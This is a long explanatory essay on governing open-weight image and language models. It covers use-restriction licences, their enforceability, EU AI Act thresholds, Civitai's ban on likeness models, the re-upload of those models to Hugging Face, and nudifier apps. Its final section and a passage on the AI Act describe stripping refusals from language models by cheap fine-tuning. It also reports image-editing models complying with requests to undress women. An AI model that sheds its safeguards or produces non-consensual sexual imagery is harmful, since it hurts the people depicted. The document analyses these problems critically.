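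MrDeepFakes closed in 2025. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported the operators' announcement that a "critical service provider" had permanently cut them off and that they had lost data. Neither the provider nor its reasons are publicly known. Losing that supplier apparently ended the site, which had operated despite Reddit's ban and seven years of disapproval.

By then, people who wanted fake nude images had simpler options. "Nudifier" websites need one photograph and no technical skill, so their users don't have to configure a graphics card or ask for help from volunteers who might refuse. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that one of these sites, Clothoff, had 1.98 million visits to its main address in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Ten of the leading sites together had over 10 million visits that October.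 It isn't known how many of these visitors had used MrDeepFakes, and most had probably never tried to train a model.

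## Licences that forbid harmful uses

Faceswap's leaders believed their licence prevented them from forbidding any use of the program. Other developers have written bans on harmful uses into their licences. The best-known of these behavioural-use licences are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). The one that mattered most to amateurs came with the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022.

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) made the original case for these licences. It proposed turning existing ethical guidelines for AI into licence clauses that developers could enforce in court. Developers would choose the clauses based on how they thought others should reuse their work. The licences would complement legislation.

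Some early RAIL licences allowed only research. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, says in *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* that it therefore introduced the name OpenRAIL for those that let anyone use and redistribute a model but keep the list of forbidden uses. Stable Diffusion has an OpenRAIL licence adapted from the one for BLOOM, a language model released earlier.

### The Stable Diffusion licence, clause by clause

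CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) begins by granting everyone who receives the model a free, worldwide and perpetual copyright licence to copy it, alter it, publish it and pass it on, subject to the other terms. The licensors claim no rights in the images the model generates. A hobbyist can therefore sell both the images and an altered version of the model.

An attachment to the licence lists eleven forbidden uses. Some are already illegal in most countries, such as exploiting minors, defaming people or breaking any applicable law. Others, such as giving medical advice, are often legal. A few depend on the user's purpose. For example, spreading false information breaks the licence only if the user means to harm someone with it.

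The list does not mention pornography or pictures of real people. Someone who makes a sexual image of a neighbour breaks the licence only if the image falls under a broader item, such as harassment, harmful personal information or a breach of local law. The drafters adapted the text from a language model's licence, which may explain why it covers predicting crime from a person's writing but omits the most obvious abuse of an image generator.

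The licence also requires people to pass on its list of prohibitions, much as the GPL requires them to pass on freedoms. Suppose a hobbyist trains a LoRA on her own watercolours and uploads it. She must make the eleven restrictions an enforceable part of whatever terms she sets, tell recipients about them, give them a copy of the original licence and mark the files she changed. She may add other conditions. Anyone who merges her LoRA into another model and publishes the result must do the same. The licence also counts a new model as a derivative if someone trains it on Stable Diffusion's output to make it perform similarly.

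In another clause, the licensors reserve the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and ask users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. They have no way to switch off a file on a home computer, though remote restriction could work for a model on a company's server.

At least one group of amateurs took the duty to pass on restrictions seriously. The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD* is a variant of a community licence with a section of prohibited uses added to match Stable Diffusion's. In a note at the top, the drafters warn that this section makes it "not a free software license" and recommend it only for Stable Diffusion derivatives, which have to carry the restrictions.

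### Meta's Llama licence

Meta's licence for Llama, its family of open-weight language models, has the same basic structure but also protects Meta's business. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) summarises the terms. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include the agreement and display "Built with Llama". A company needs a separate licence if its services had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Meta grants people who live in the European Union no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A hobbyist in Berlin therefore may not fine-tune one, even for a harmless purpose, but may use products that contain the models.

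Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* lists forbidden uses in a separate policy, which bans spam, fake reviews, impersonating someone without consent and presenting the model's output as human. Yannic Kilcher's bots would probably have broken that last rule if they had run on Llama 4. Users must also tell the people they serve about any known dangers of their system.

Some other licence duties are much easier to check than the bans on harmful use. Under Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License*, anyone who uses Llama or its output to improve another model and then distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama" and include a fixed copyright notice in a text file. Meta can find missing names and notices by searching a model hub, but that search won't show whether someone is using a downloaded model to write fake reviews.

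*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares what happens when users breach different models' terms. Under Llama 4's terms, the user's permission ends, while the terms of Stable Diffusion, Google's Gemma and the Chinese company DeepSeek allow use to be restricted. Alibaba's Qwen models also have a usage policy, but their documentation pages do not mention it, and the models are released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not list forbidden uses.

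### The free-software objection and the drafters' reply

The free-software movement rejects these licences because they contradict Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative has campaigned against Meta's use of the term "open source". Its article *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* complains that Meta keeps using the term although each new version of the licence fails the standard definition.

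Slashdot's *Meta's License for Its Llama 3.1 AI Model* quotes the Free Software Foundation's objection that the licence gives Meta powers that only democratically elected lawmakers should exercise. This objection is weak when a clause bans what the law already bans, because the clause only gives the developer a way to act on the existing ban. It is stronger when a licence bans lawful conduct. For example, Stable Diffusion's publishers used its licence to forbid everyone from interpreting medical scans with the model, and a doctor who disagrees has no way to appeal.

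McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), one of whom helped develop the original licences, give the drafters' side in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*. They concede that use restrictions obviously contradict the free-software principles, but reply that developers want both to release powerful models and to limit negligent or malicious use, and that a licence lets them attempt both. Coraline Ada Ehmke of the Ethical Source Movement makes a related point in the Stack Overflow article. She says that traditional open source measures success by adoption, especially by large technology companies, whereas her movement cares about the effects on people. A restriction may therefore be worthwhile even if it loses a project some users.

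The drafters have also tried to address the worry that every author would forbid something different. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024), McDuff and colleagues examined the licences of more than 170,000 model repositories and interviewed researchers who had adopted them. They argued for standard wording with room for variation in fields such as medicine, and offered an online generator with ten mandatory clauses and fifteen optional ones, which people used to make 308 licences in fourteen months. They also found that most of the popular licences they compared shared at least a tenth of their two-word phrases with another.

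Similar wording helps a reader, but fifteen optional clauses allow 32,768 combinations, so a merged model can still inherit several different lists of forbidden uses. The worry about many incompatible rules therefore remains reasonable, though few amateurs seem to share it.

### What an owner needs to enforce the list

A model's owner needs a legal right in the weights to enforce a licence's list of forbidden uses, and it is doubtful that one exists. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licences as copyright conditions. Those rulings may not extend to model weights, which are calculated by a training program rather than written by people. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), an American law article, argues that model makers probably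 own no copyright in their weights, and that many licences with "responsible AI" restrictions are probably unenforceable. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, similarly describes weights as neither expressive works nor discrete inventions.

Copyright matters because it can be enforced against people who never agreed to the licence. Suppose Anna publishes a model, Ben fine-tunes it and uploads the result without the licence, and Carl downloads Ben's version and uses it for harassment. If Anna owns a copyright in the weights, she can argue that Carl needed her permission and never had it for that purpose. Without a copyright she has to rely on contract law, and Carl has no contract with her. She may have a claim against Ben, but he only forgot to include the licence. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* adds that copyright law may override some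 contractual limits on copying even between people who did make an agreement. It recommends, much as the Free Software Foundation does, that legislatures decide which uses of AI are bad and that developers rely more on technical safeguards.

Breaches are also hard to prove, because most happen on private computers. McDuff and colleagues, who favour these licences, describe the tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking". Software that scans code can show that a project contains a restricted model, but not how anyone uses it. The researchers suggest putting hidden marks in a model or its output, and creating a public forum for reporting violations. A mark could link a harmful picture to Stable Diffusion, but if a model has millions of copies, its owner would still have to find out who made the picture.

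The owner may also have little reason to look for violations. The copyright notice in Stable Diffusion's licence names two researchers, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, and unspecified "contributors". The agreement is between them and the user, so a woman who finds a fake image of herself probably cannot enforce it. She would have to persuade the licensors to spend their own money on a case they might lose at the first step. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that academics and small organisations may struggle even to learn how people use their models, and warn that unenforced licences could lead to cynicism and more violations.

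### Takedowns over other grievances

No model owner is publicly known to have relied on a clause against harmful use in a lawsuit or takedown. Owners may have sent private warnings that went unreported, but four years is a long time for a widely used kind of licence to go without a public case.

Owners have also acted on grounds other than harmful use. In March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a notice demanding that it remove material and act against the account holder (Meta, 2023). Meta claimed that it owned the rights and had not authorised the use, but did not allege that anyone had done harm with the material. The technology site Techyon reports that a hobby project later removed its altered Llama models after a legal notice on Meta's behalf and set up a copy of its code with a German host. AI Productivity, a site about AI tools, notes that the specific legal claims were not fully public, so the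 notice may have had nothing to do with a forbidden use.

Copyright takedown notices can succeed even if the legal claim is weak. A host that ignores one may become liable itself, and an unpaid developer has little reason to fund a test case over who owns model weights. Meta's lawyers can therefore get some models removed without a court ruling. This takes a large company little effort, but the models can reappear on another host.

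Amateurs have used the same procedure against one another. In dbzer0's *AI Horde's AGPL3 hordelib receives DMCA take-down from hlky*, the maintainer of an image-generation library describes a demand to take down his entire repository. He had removed copyright and licence statements from some files by another developer, thinking the project's licence covered them. All the conditions for enforcement were present: a person had written the code, anyone could see the missing lines, the maintainer was easy to find, and the other developer was annoyed enough to act. Harmful use of a downloaded model rarely meets even two of these conditions.

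### How often the restrictions disappear

Researchers can check whether derivative models keep the original licence, though they can't observe how people use models at home. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared licence labels in 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models. The label changed in 14.98% of the pairs, mostly from restrictive licences, such as Gemma's, Llama's and the OpenRAIL family, to open-source ones. Gemma's licence was most often replaced by Apache 2.0 or MIT, both permissive licences, even though it requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement.

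Laufer and colleagues suggest that the attraction of openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement, but carelessness is at least as plausible an explanation, since someone who barely describes a model is unlikely to have thought hard about its licence. They also found that a derivative's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that around 30% of derivatives had text labelled as automatically generated.

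The 14.98% includes changes between licences that never restricted use, so it is not a count of violations. Stable Diffusion's licence also allows a derivative to carry different terms as long as the eleven restrictions remain, and some of the relabelled models may have kept those restrictions in a separate file. Even where the label is unchanged, the uploader may have left out the required text.

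Licence restrictions seem to be lost much more often when people put models into applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected data on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, then searched GitHub for code that loaded the more popular models, excluding code that only mentioned them in comments. Of the 362,424 links they found between a model and a project, 35.5% broke the model's licence by the researchers' rules. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licences led to projects that kept such a licence. Most of the projects used permissive licences without the original restrictions.

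The 35.5% depends heavily on Jewitt and colleagues' assumption that an application must include the terms of any AI-specific licence on the model it uses. Moves from such a licence to a permissive one made up 84.9% of the violations they counted. When they applied the rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool, which they consider unsuited to AI licences, the 35.5% fell to 3.2%.

Whether a project breaches the model's licence depends largely on whether it distributes the model. A small program may contain only the model's name and fetch the weights from Hugging Face when it runs. The original licence is then still on the page the weights came from. Stable Diffusion's rules on redistribution would hardly apply to that program's author, though another clause requires everyone to make their own users comply. The study is good evidence that application developers ignore the restrictions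 when choosing a licence, but weaker evidence that a third of them would lose in court.

Developers neglect easier duties as well. In the 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and looked closely at those that used only permissive licences. These licences require little more than keeping the licence text and the copyright notice, but 95.8% of the models lacked the full text. Only 5.75% of applications using models with complete notices preserved those notices. By contrast, 74.2% of the applications included both the licence text and a copyright notice for their own code.

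If most people don't copy a licence file that restricts nothing, use restrictions probably disappear more from habit than from a wish to misuse models. Hugging Face could help by automatically copying a parent model's licence terms into each derivative. The hobbyist with the watercolour LoRA would then comply without effort, but a harasser could ignore the terms as easily as before.

### Models without the restrictions

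Restrictive licences spread quickly at first, rising from almost nothing to over 20% of models in the eighteen months from mid-2022, according to McDuff and colleagues. In their 2025 count, 12.1% of the nearly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face had use restrictions and 61.5% had open-source licences. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* puts AI-specific licences at 19% in the same year. The studies classify licences differently, so the apparent fall may not be real, but restricted models were clearly a minority.

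Builders who dislike the restrictions can easily avoid them by starting from a different model, such as Qwen. Meta, which had imposed some of the most widely read use restrictions, has also released a model without them. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced in August that the new 30-billion-parameter model would come under Apache 2.0. Willison's *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026) welcomed the "clean" licence as an improvement on Llama's "janky" ones.

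Nobody has measured whether any of these licences reduced harmful use, though some hobbyists may have read the terms and thought again.

### When EU law treats a modifier as a provider

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Many models that amateurs alter exceed that figure, so an amateur might reasonably worry that uploading a fine-tuned version would make them a provider.

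The European Commission has largely removed this worry. Its *General FAQ* explains that people who modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases, when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, their duties cover only the modification, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

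The guidelines, which the European Commission (2025) published with an annex on calculating training compute, allow an estimate from either the hardware or the model's design. For ordinary language models, a common estimate by design is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and another four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore took about

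6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

One-third of that is 2.4 × 10^23. If a hobbyist fine-tunes all the weights on 100 million tokens, which is a large dataset for one person, the run takes

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^8) = 4.8 × 10^18 operations.

The threshold is 50,000 times higher than that. To reach it, the hobbyist would need to train on 5 trillion tokens, which few people outside a large company could afford.

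If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold is one-third of 10^23 operations, or one-third of 10^25 for models that pose systemic risks, according to the law firm Freshfields. Even the lower figure is nearly 7,000 times what the hobbyist used.

The Commission uses computing as a proxy for what it cares about, which Freshfields describes as a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This is a sensible proxy for new abilities, which usually take a lot of training, but a poor one for the removal of safeguards. The experiment that made Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request used a hundred examples. At 500 tokens each, one pass over that many examples would take about 2.4 × 10^15 operations on the 8-billion-parameter model, one hundred-millionth of the threshold. The person who uploads the result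 does not become a provider under this test, though laws against particular acts, such as making sexual deepfakes, apply however little computing they used.

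## Civitai and the ban on models of real people

The Stable Diffusion licence did not mention pictures of real people, so the sites where hobbyists shared altered versions of the model had to decide what to allow. The busiest of these sites, Civitai, opened in November 2022, three months after the model came out. For two and a half years it banned sexual images of real people but accepted models that could make them. It banned models of real people in May 2025, the same week it lost its ability to take card payments.

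### A rule about images

Civitai is a model hub where users upload models, post pictures they have made with them, and like and tip one another's work. In November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). It had raised over $5 million from investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

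Most of the models are LoRAs. Anyone who downloads a LoRA of a person can place that person in any scene they can describe, without supplying a photograph. Earlier face-swapping tools needed an existing picture or video to alter. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes uploaders who had used as few as 20 photographs to make a LoRA, and a tutorial that promised results in 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

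Civitai's policy prohibited "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context" and let people ask the site to remove their likeness. But the ban applied to the pictures on the site, so a model of an actress was acceptable as long as the sample images on its page were decent.

Emanuel Maiberg, a journalist at 404 Media, watched people exploit this in online groups that traded fake pornography. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how they downloaded one model of a woman and another of a sex act, combined the two on their own or rented computers, and posted the results elsewhere. Civitai allowed both models, and the forbidden picture never appeared on its site.

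The site's own image generator had a similar weakness. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that Civitai began blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, but that the generator still produced sexual images of other celebrities.

In late 2023, Civitai added "bounties", which let users offer a reward for a model or picture they wanted someone else to make. Users who couldn't train a LoRA themselves could now pay someone to do it in Buzz, a virtual currency that cost a dollar per thousand. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found that many early requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all women, and that at least one was for a private person with no significant presence online.

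Civitai could enforce a rule about models when it had one. It strictly prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make them. The site also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Its record was worse for other material of this kind. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found that about 5.6% of the popular models whose training captions they could read had captions with terms that typically refer to sexualised depictions of minors.

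### Three counts of what people made

Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of all 34,439 Civitai models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024. The models had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and monthly uploads had risen to almost 2,400 by December 2024. Some of the subjects were little known. Over a thousand models carried an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers.

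The hundred most popular models, 97 of which depicted women, accounted for only about a tenth of the downloads, so demand was spread over many victims. Supply was more concentrated. Half of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded such models had uploaded just one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the most active uploaders, which would take a host far less work than reviewing every file.

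Money doesn't seem to have been the main attraction for these uploaders. In total, their models had earned about 1.5 million Buzz in tips, or roughly $1,500. Civitai also offered them recognition through what Wagner and Cetinic call a "celebrity-creator leaderboard".

The tags are weak evidence of what people did with the models. Only 0.2% of the models had the tag "nude" and 14.5% had "sexy", but an uploader who advertised a sexual purpose risked breaking Civitai's rules. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images to find out more.

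They also compared Civitai with Hugging Face by reading the names and descriptions of 15,349 models derived from Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer image model from Black Forest Labs. They left out rarely downloaded models.

| Original model | Site | Derivatives examined | Derivatives that copy a real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Civitai | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
| Stable Diffusion | Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) |
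| Flux | Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |
| Flux | Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 (14%) |

About 96% of these likeness models depicted women. Hugging Face had few of them, and uploaders did not yet have a reason to leave Civitai. Hugging Face's content policy was stricter on paper than Civitai's, prohibiting content published without the explicit consent of the people represented.

Wagner and Cetinic used a different label, Civitai's own mark for models depicting a "person of interest". In January 2025 it was on 33,804 of the site's 221,304 adapters, or 15%. The total is close to the one from Hawkins and colleagues, presumably because both teams counted mostly the same files. The mark also means that Civitai could have found tens of thousands of these models in its own database whenever it wanted to remove them.

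Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file names and asked three language models to identify each person. They kept an answer only if at least two models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on gender. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and adult performers were the second largest among women. The method works only for people with a public record, so it misses the private individuals who would find it hardest to get fake pornography of themselves taken down.

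Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025 to study what people asked for. They used a language model to sort the bounties by theme, then checked by hand every request that seemed to involve a real person. They confirmed 323, of which 290 (90%) involved women. According to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*, 86% of the deepfake requests involved LoRAs, which the person who paid could keep using and share.

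Only 24 of the 323 bounties were openly sexual. That may be an undercount, because the language model rejected very explicit images, so Ghosh and colleagues had it search those bounties by text alone. Civitai was supposed to display a notice on requests for real people saying that only work-safe images were permitted, but the notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests and only 58% of the sexual ones.

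The most active fifth of requesters in each category posted 56% of the deepfake bounties and 53% of the non-sexual ones, so deepfake requests were only slightly more concentrated among heavy users. Some people who requested deepfakes evidently knew that consent was an issue. When other users questioned the ethics of one request, the requester replied that the pictures showed their wife. Civitai had no way to check this claim, and a wife would have had no say in the request.

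### The loss of card payments

In spring 2025, a payment firm that Civitai did not name demanded changes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* lists the resulting bans, which covered incest, self-harm, several fetishes, hypnosis and guns pointed at people. Civitai also stopped users from earning money from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find.

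Civitai lost the account despite these concessions. In the week of 19 May, it announced that it would stop taking card payments on 23 May. After that, users could not buy Buzz or start a membership, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* explains.

Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the removal of every model and image based on a real person, however innocent. The ban covered fan art of film characters if it looked like the actors, such as Indiana Jones drawn to resemble Harrison Ford. Civitai wrote that the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be finished that week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law on intimate images that President Trump had signed on 19 May. Civitai hoped to bring likeness models back if the industry could agree on a way to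 verify consent.

The payment firms were almost certainly the immediate cause of the ban. The Take It Down Act gave platforms a year to prepare, and it covers intimate images, not models or family-friendly pictures. The AI Act's rules on synthetic media, as Hawkins and colleagues summarise them, mostly require the makers of image generators to mark the output as artificial. Neither law required Civitai to delete a LoRA of Harrison Ford within a week, though they may have made payment firms more nervous about the site.

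The payment firms left Civitai to search for offending files, so they did not have to find one themselves or prove that anybody had misused it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) shows why pressure on hosts can be effective. Its diagram of the supply chain for open-weight models that can make sexual deepfakes includes tens of companies that develop the models, thousands of people who modify them and millions of users, but only tens of sites that distribute them.

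Such pressure is also crude. The firm that objected to fake pornography of real women apparently also objected to hypnosis, and hobbyists who made images of either had nobody to appeal to. The likeness ban also removed models that people could have used for satire, including two of Vladimir Putin.

The ban affected the people it targeted. Maiberg found users of a Telegram channel for fake pornography urging one another to save models before they disappeared, then complaining that many were already gone. One prolific maker wrote that the removals "really affect me". Years of critical press coverage and a written policy against sexual images had not achieved this.

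### The re-upload campaign

Civitai users had begun to organise an archive earlier in May, when the company first mentioned pressure from payment firms. They met on the chat platform Discord and tried to copy models before Civitai removed them. Civitai had promised uploaders "a short period of time" with their files, but many models became inaccessible sooner than the archivists expected. One archivist told the group that "many thousands" could not be backed up.

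By July the Discord channel had hundreds of members. Some shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. The copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", and nothing on their pages indicated whom they depicted. Users looking for a particular person went to a separate website that the archivists had built, which showed the model's old name, sample pictures and links to the copies.

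404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 likeness models deleted by Civitai had working copies on Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic had compiled a list of at least 50,000 such models that Civitai had deleted since the change of policy. They had each model's name, old address and file hash, a string of characters computed from the file's contents that can be used to identify copies. The reporter found the Hugging Face copies by looking up the listed models on the archivists' website.

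About a tenth of the deleted models were available again within two months. The true share must be higher, because the search covered only copies that the archivists had listed, and they were still adding more. It did not cover other hosts, private chat groups or the makers' own computers, and the makers could upload their work again wherever they liked. Above all, people had downloaded these models about 15 million times before the ban, and Civitai could not recall those files.

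Even so, the ban made the models harder to get for anyone who hadn't already downloaded them. Before it, anyone could search for a name on a popular site, compare sample pictures and download the model with the best reviews. Afterwards they had to know that the archive existed and where to find it, and a search of Hugging Face would have found no copy of most of the deleted models. The missing copies matter most for little-known people, because a famous actress is likely to have several models and an obscure streamer may have only one.

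A journalist at the newsletter Transformer found the search easy with the help of the archivists' website. The blank names may have been a bigger obstacle for the victims. They had to find a model of themselves before they could report it, and searching Hugging Face for their own names no longer worked.

The ban also took away the audience, tips and bounties that had encouraged people to make new models. This could be its largest effect, since an archive only preserves existing models. But the three teams' counts stop around January 2025, so they cannot show whether people made fewer likeness models afterwards.

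### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the copies were still there, along with a model that made sexual images in which an actress looked like a teenager. After Transformer sent the company a list of web addresses, Hugging Face removed some of the models but not all, and it did not ban the few accounts that had uploaded much of the archive.

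Hugging Face could easily have banned those accounts. It could also have compared its files' hashes with those of the deleted models, which would have exposed exact copies whatever their names. Uploaders could have defeated that check by changing a few characters in each file, but they would have had to alter thousands of files and update their index.

Hugging Face's policy was ambiguous. Hawkins and colleagues thought that any model of a real person probably broke it unless that person had consented. 404 Media found that it explicitly banned sexual content made without consent, but not the models themselves. Hugging Face had publicly criticised fake pornography, but it did not face the threat from payment firms that had moved Civitai, because the archivists uploaded and downloaded their files for free and there were no sales to interrupt.

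### Both sites in 2026

Civitai kept the ban but did not remove everything it covered. Ghosh and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that sexual and non-sexual deepfakes still appeared to be on the site. Biometric Update reported in February, citing *MIT Technology Review*, that old deepfake requests and responses remained available. Visitors could therefore still get some of the models made for bounties, although the ban covered new uploads.

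Civitai also remained a source of sexual models that do not copy any particular person. *Video Deepfake Abuse* traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video to a few open-weight models, notably the Wan 2 family, and reports that a small number of sites, including Civitai, distribute most of the altered versions of these models. A ban on models of real people does not apply to a general-purpose model, even if its users supply the likeness.

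That has become the larger problem on Hugging Face. The site lets users run models in a web browser through small hosted apps called Spaces, many of which edit photographs. For *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces in July 2026. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a six-word request to make her topless. Seven complied. They also used a language model to review the code of the most popular Spaces that produce images or video, and found that 3% checked their output and none checked what users submitted.

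The two researchers then set up their own editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned only an error message. Although the Spaces were not advertised as sexual, 73% of the 1,081 different requests they received in a week were. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% involved a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests showed someone recognisable. The rest seemed to show ordinary people, although some of the pictures may have been AI-generated.

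One week of requests to a few Spaces cannot represent the whole site, and people who want such pictures may try one Space after another until something works. Most likeness LoRAs on Civitai were of public figures, and making one takes a set of photographs and some skill. By contrast, an editing app needs only one photograph, so a user can choose a classmate or a colleague. Even a perfectly enforced ban on likeness models would not have stopped any of these requests.

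In July, a researcher at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, told WIRED that dozens of models naming real people were still on Hugging Face. A month earlier, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* had reported that the site also hosted tools for making fake nudes of sitting members of Congress.

Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service for illegal content and the media regulator. In the United States, Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee (2026), sent Hugging Face's chief executive a list of questions. Her letter notes that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards, but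 had also said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

A host may not need to inspect every prompt. A 5 August update to the web page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce such images. It had already found Spaces that could. Hugging Face could run a similar test once for each app and again when the app changed, but it would still have to decide what to do with a general editing tool that fails the test.

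### Laws on images and laws on tools

Most of the laws apply to people who publish sexual deepfakes. The Take It Down Act covers both authentic and computer-generated intimate images, and also prohibits threats to publish them (Rosenfeld and Myers, *2025 Take It Down Act*, 2025). Since 19 May 2026, sites that mainly host users' content have had to remove such images on request (Skadden, *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images*, 2025). A woman can use this procedure against a picture of herself, but it is much less clear that she can use it against a LoRA, which depicts nothing until somebody runs it.

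An EU directive of May 2024 has a similar limit. It requires member states to criminalize producing or altering sexually explicit material that appears to show a real person and then making it available to the public. Someone who only uploads the model has not produced or shared such material. When Transformer looked into the re-uploaded models in July 2025, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes.

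Prosecutors have also concentrated on images. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 websites that hosted sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, according to gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). The district attorney targeted the sites that displayed the images, not the people who had made the models.

An amendment to the EU's AI Act goes further. It would ban from the EU market AI systems that are designed to create sexual images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against doing so. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026. It was due to apply from 2 December, but the Council of the EU still had to adopt it when Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote in July. They expected it to cover both the companies that develop such systems and the users who make the images. The British government also planned to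 ban "nudify" apps by the end of 2026.

Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the EU ban as depending on a system's purpose and safeguards. Those criteria suit amateur work better than the thresholds for general-purpose models, because a hobbyist's fine-tuning falls far below those thresholds. An app that openly offers to undress people is the clearest target, and an image editor with no filter may be another. A LoRA of an actress with non-sexual sample pictures is a harder case because it isn't a complete system, its uploader can deny any sexual purpose, and the safeguards would have to be in the image model that somebody else combines it with.

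## Language models altered to stop refusing

Hobbyists who alter language models to stop them refusing requests usually advertise the change in the upload's name, whereas the people who re-uploaded models banned by Civitai gave the copies blank names to hide them. The hobbyists know the safety norm against publishing a capable model stripped of the refusals its maker trained into it, and many reject that norm on principle.

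Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train or edit out most of its refusals, with little loss of ability on other tasks. The company that made the model cannot recall it, so enforcement falls mainly to the sites that host altered copies.

### From LLaMA to a common hobby

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) starts a timeline of important open-weight models with LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023. Meta sent the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but someone posted them publicly within about a week. Hobbyists gathered on forums such as Reddit's LocalLLaMA to help one another run models at home.

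LLaMA could only continue a text, so university groups and hobbyists fine-tuned it to answer questions, commonly using ChatGPT's answers as training examples. Some of those answers were refusals, so the new chatbots learned to refuse too, without anyone having decided that they should. Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, published versions without the refusals. Later in 2023 he received a grant from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that also invested in Civitai. According to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*, the firm wanted open-source developers to be able to keep working without having to make money.

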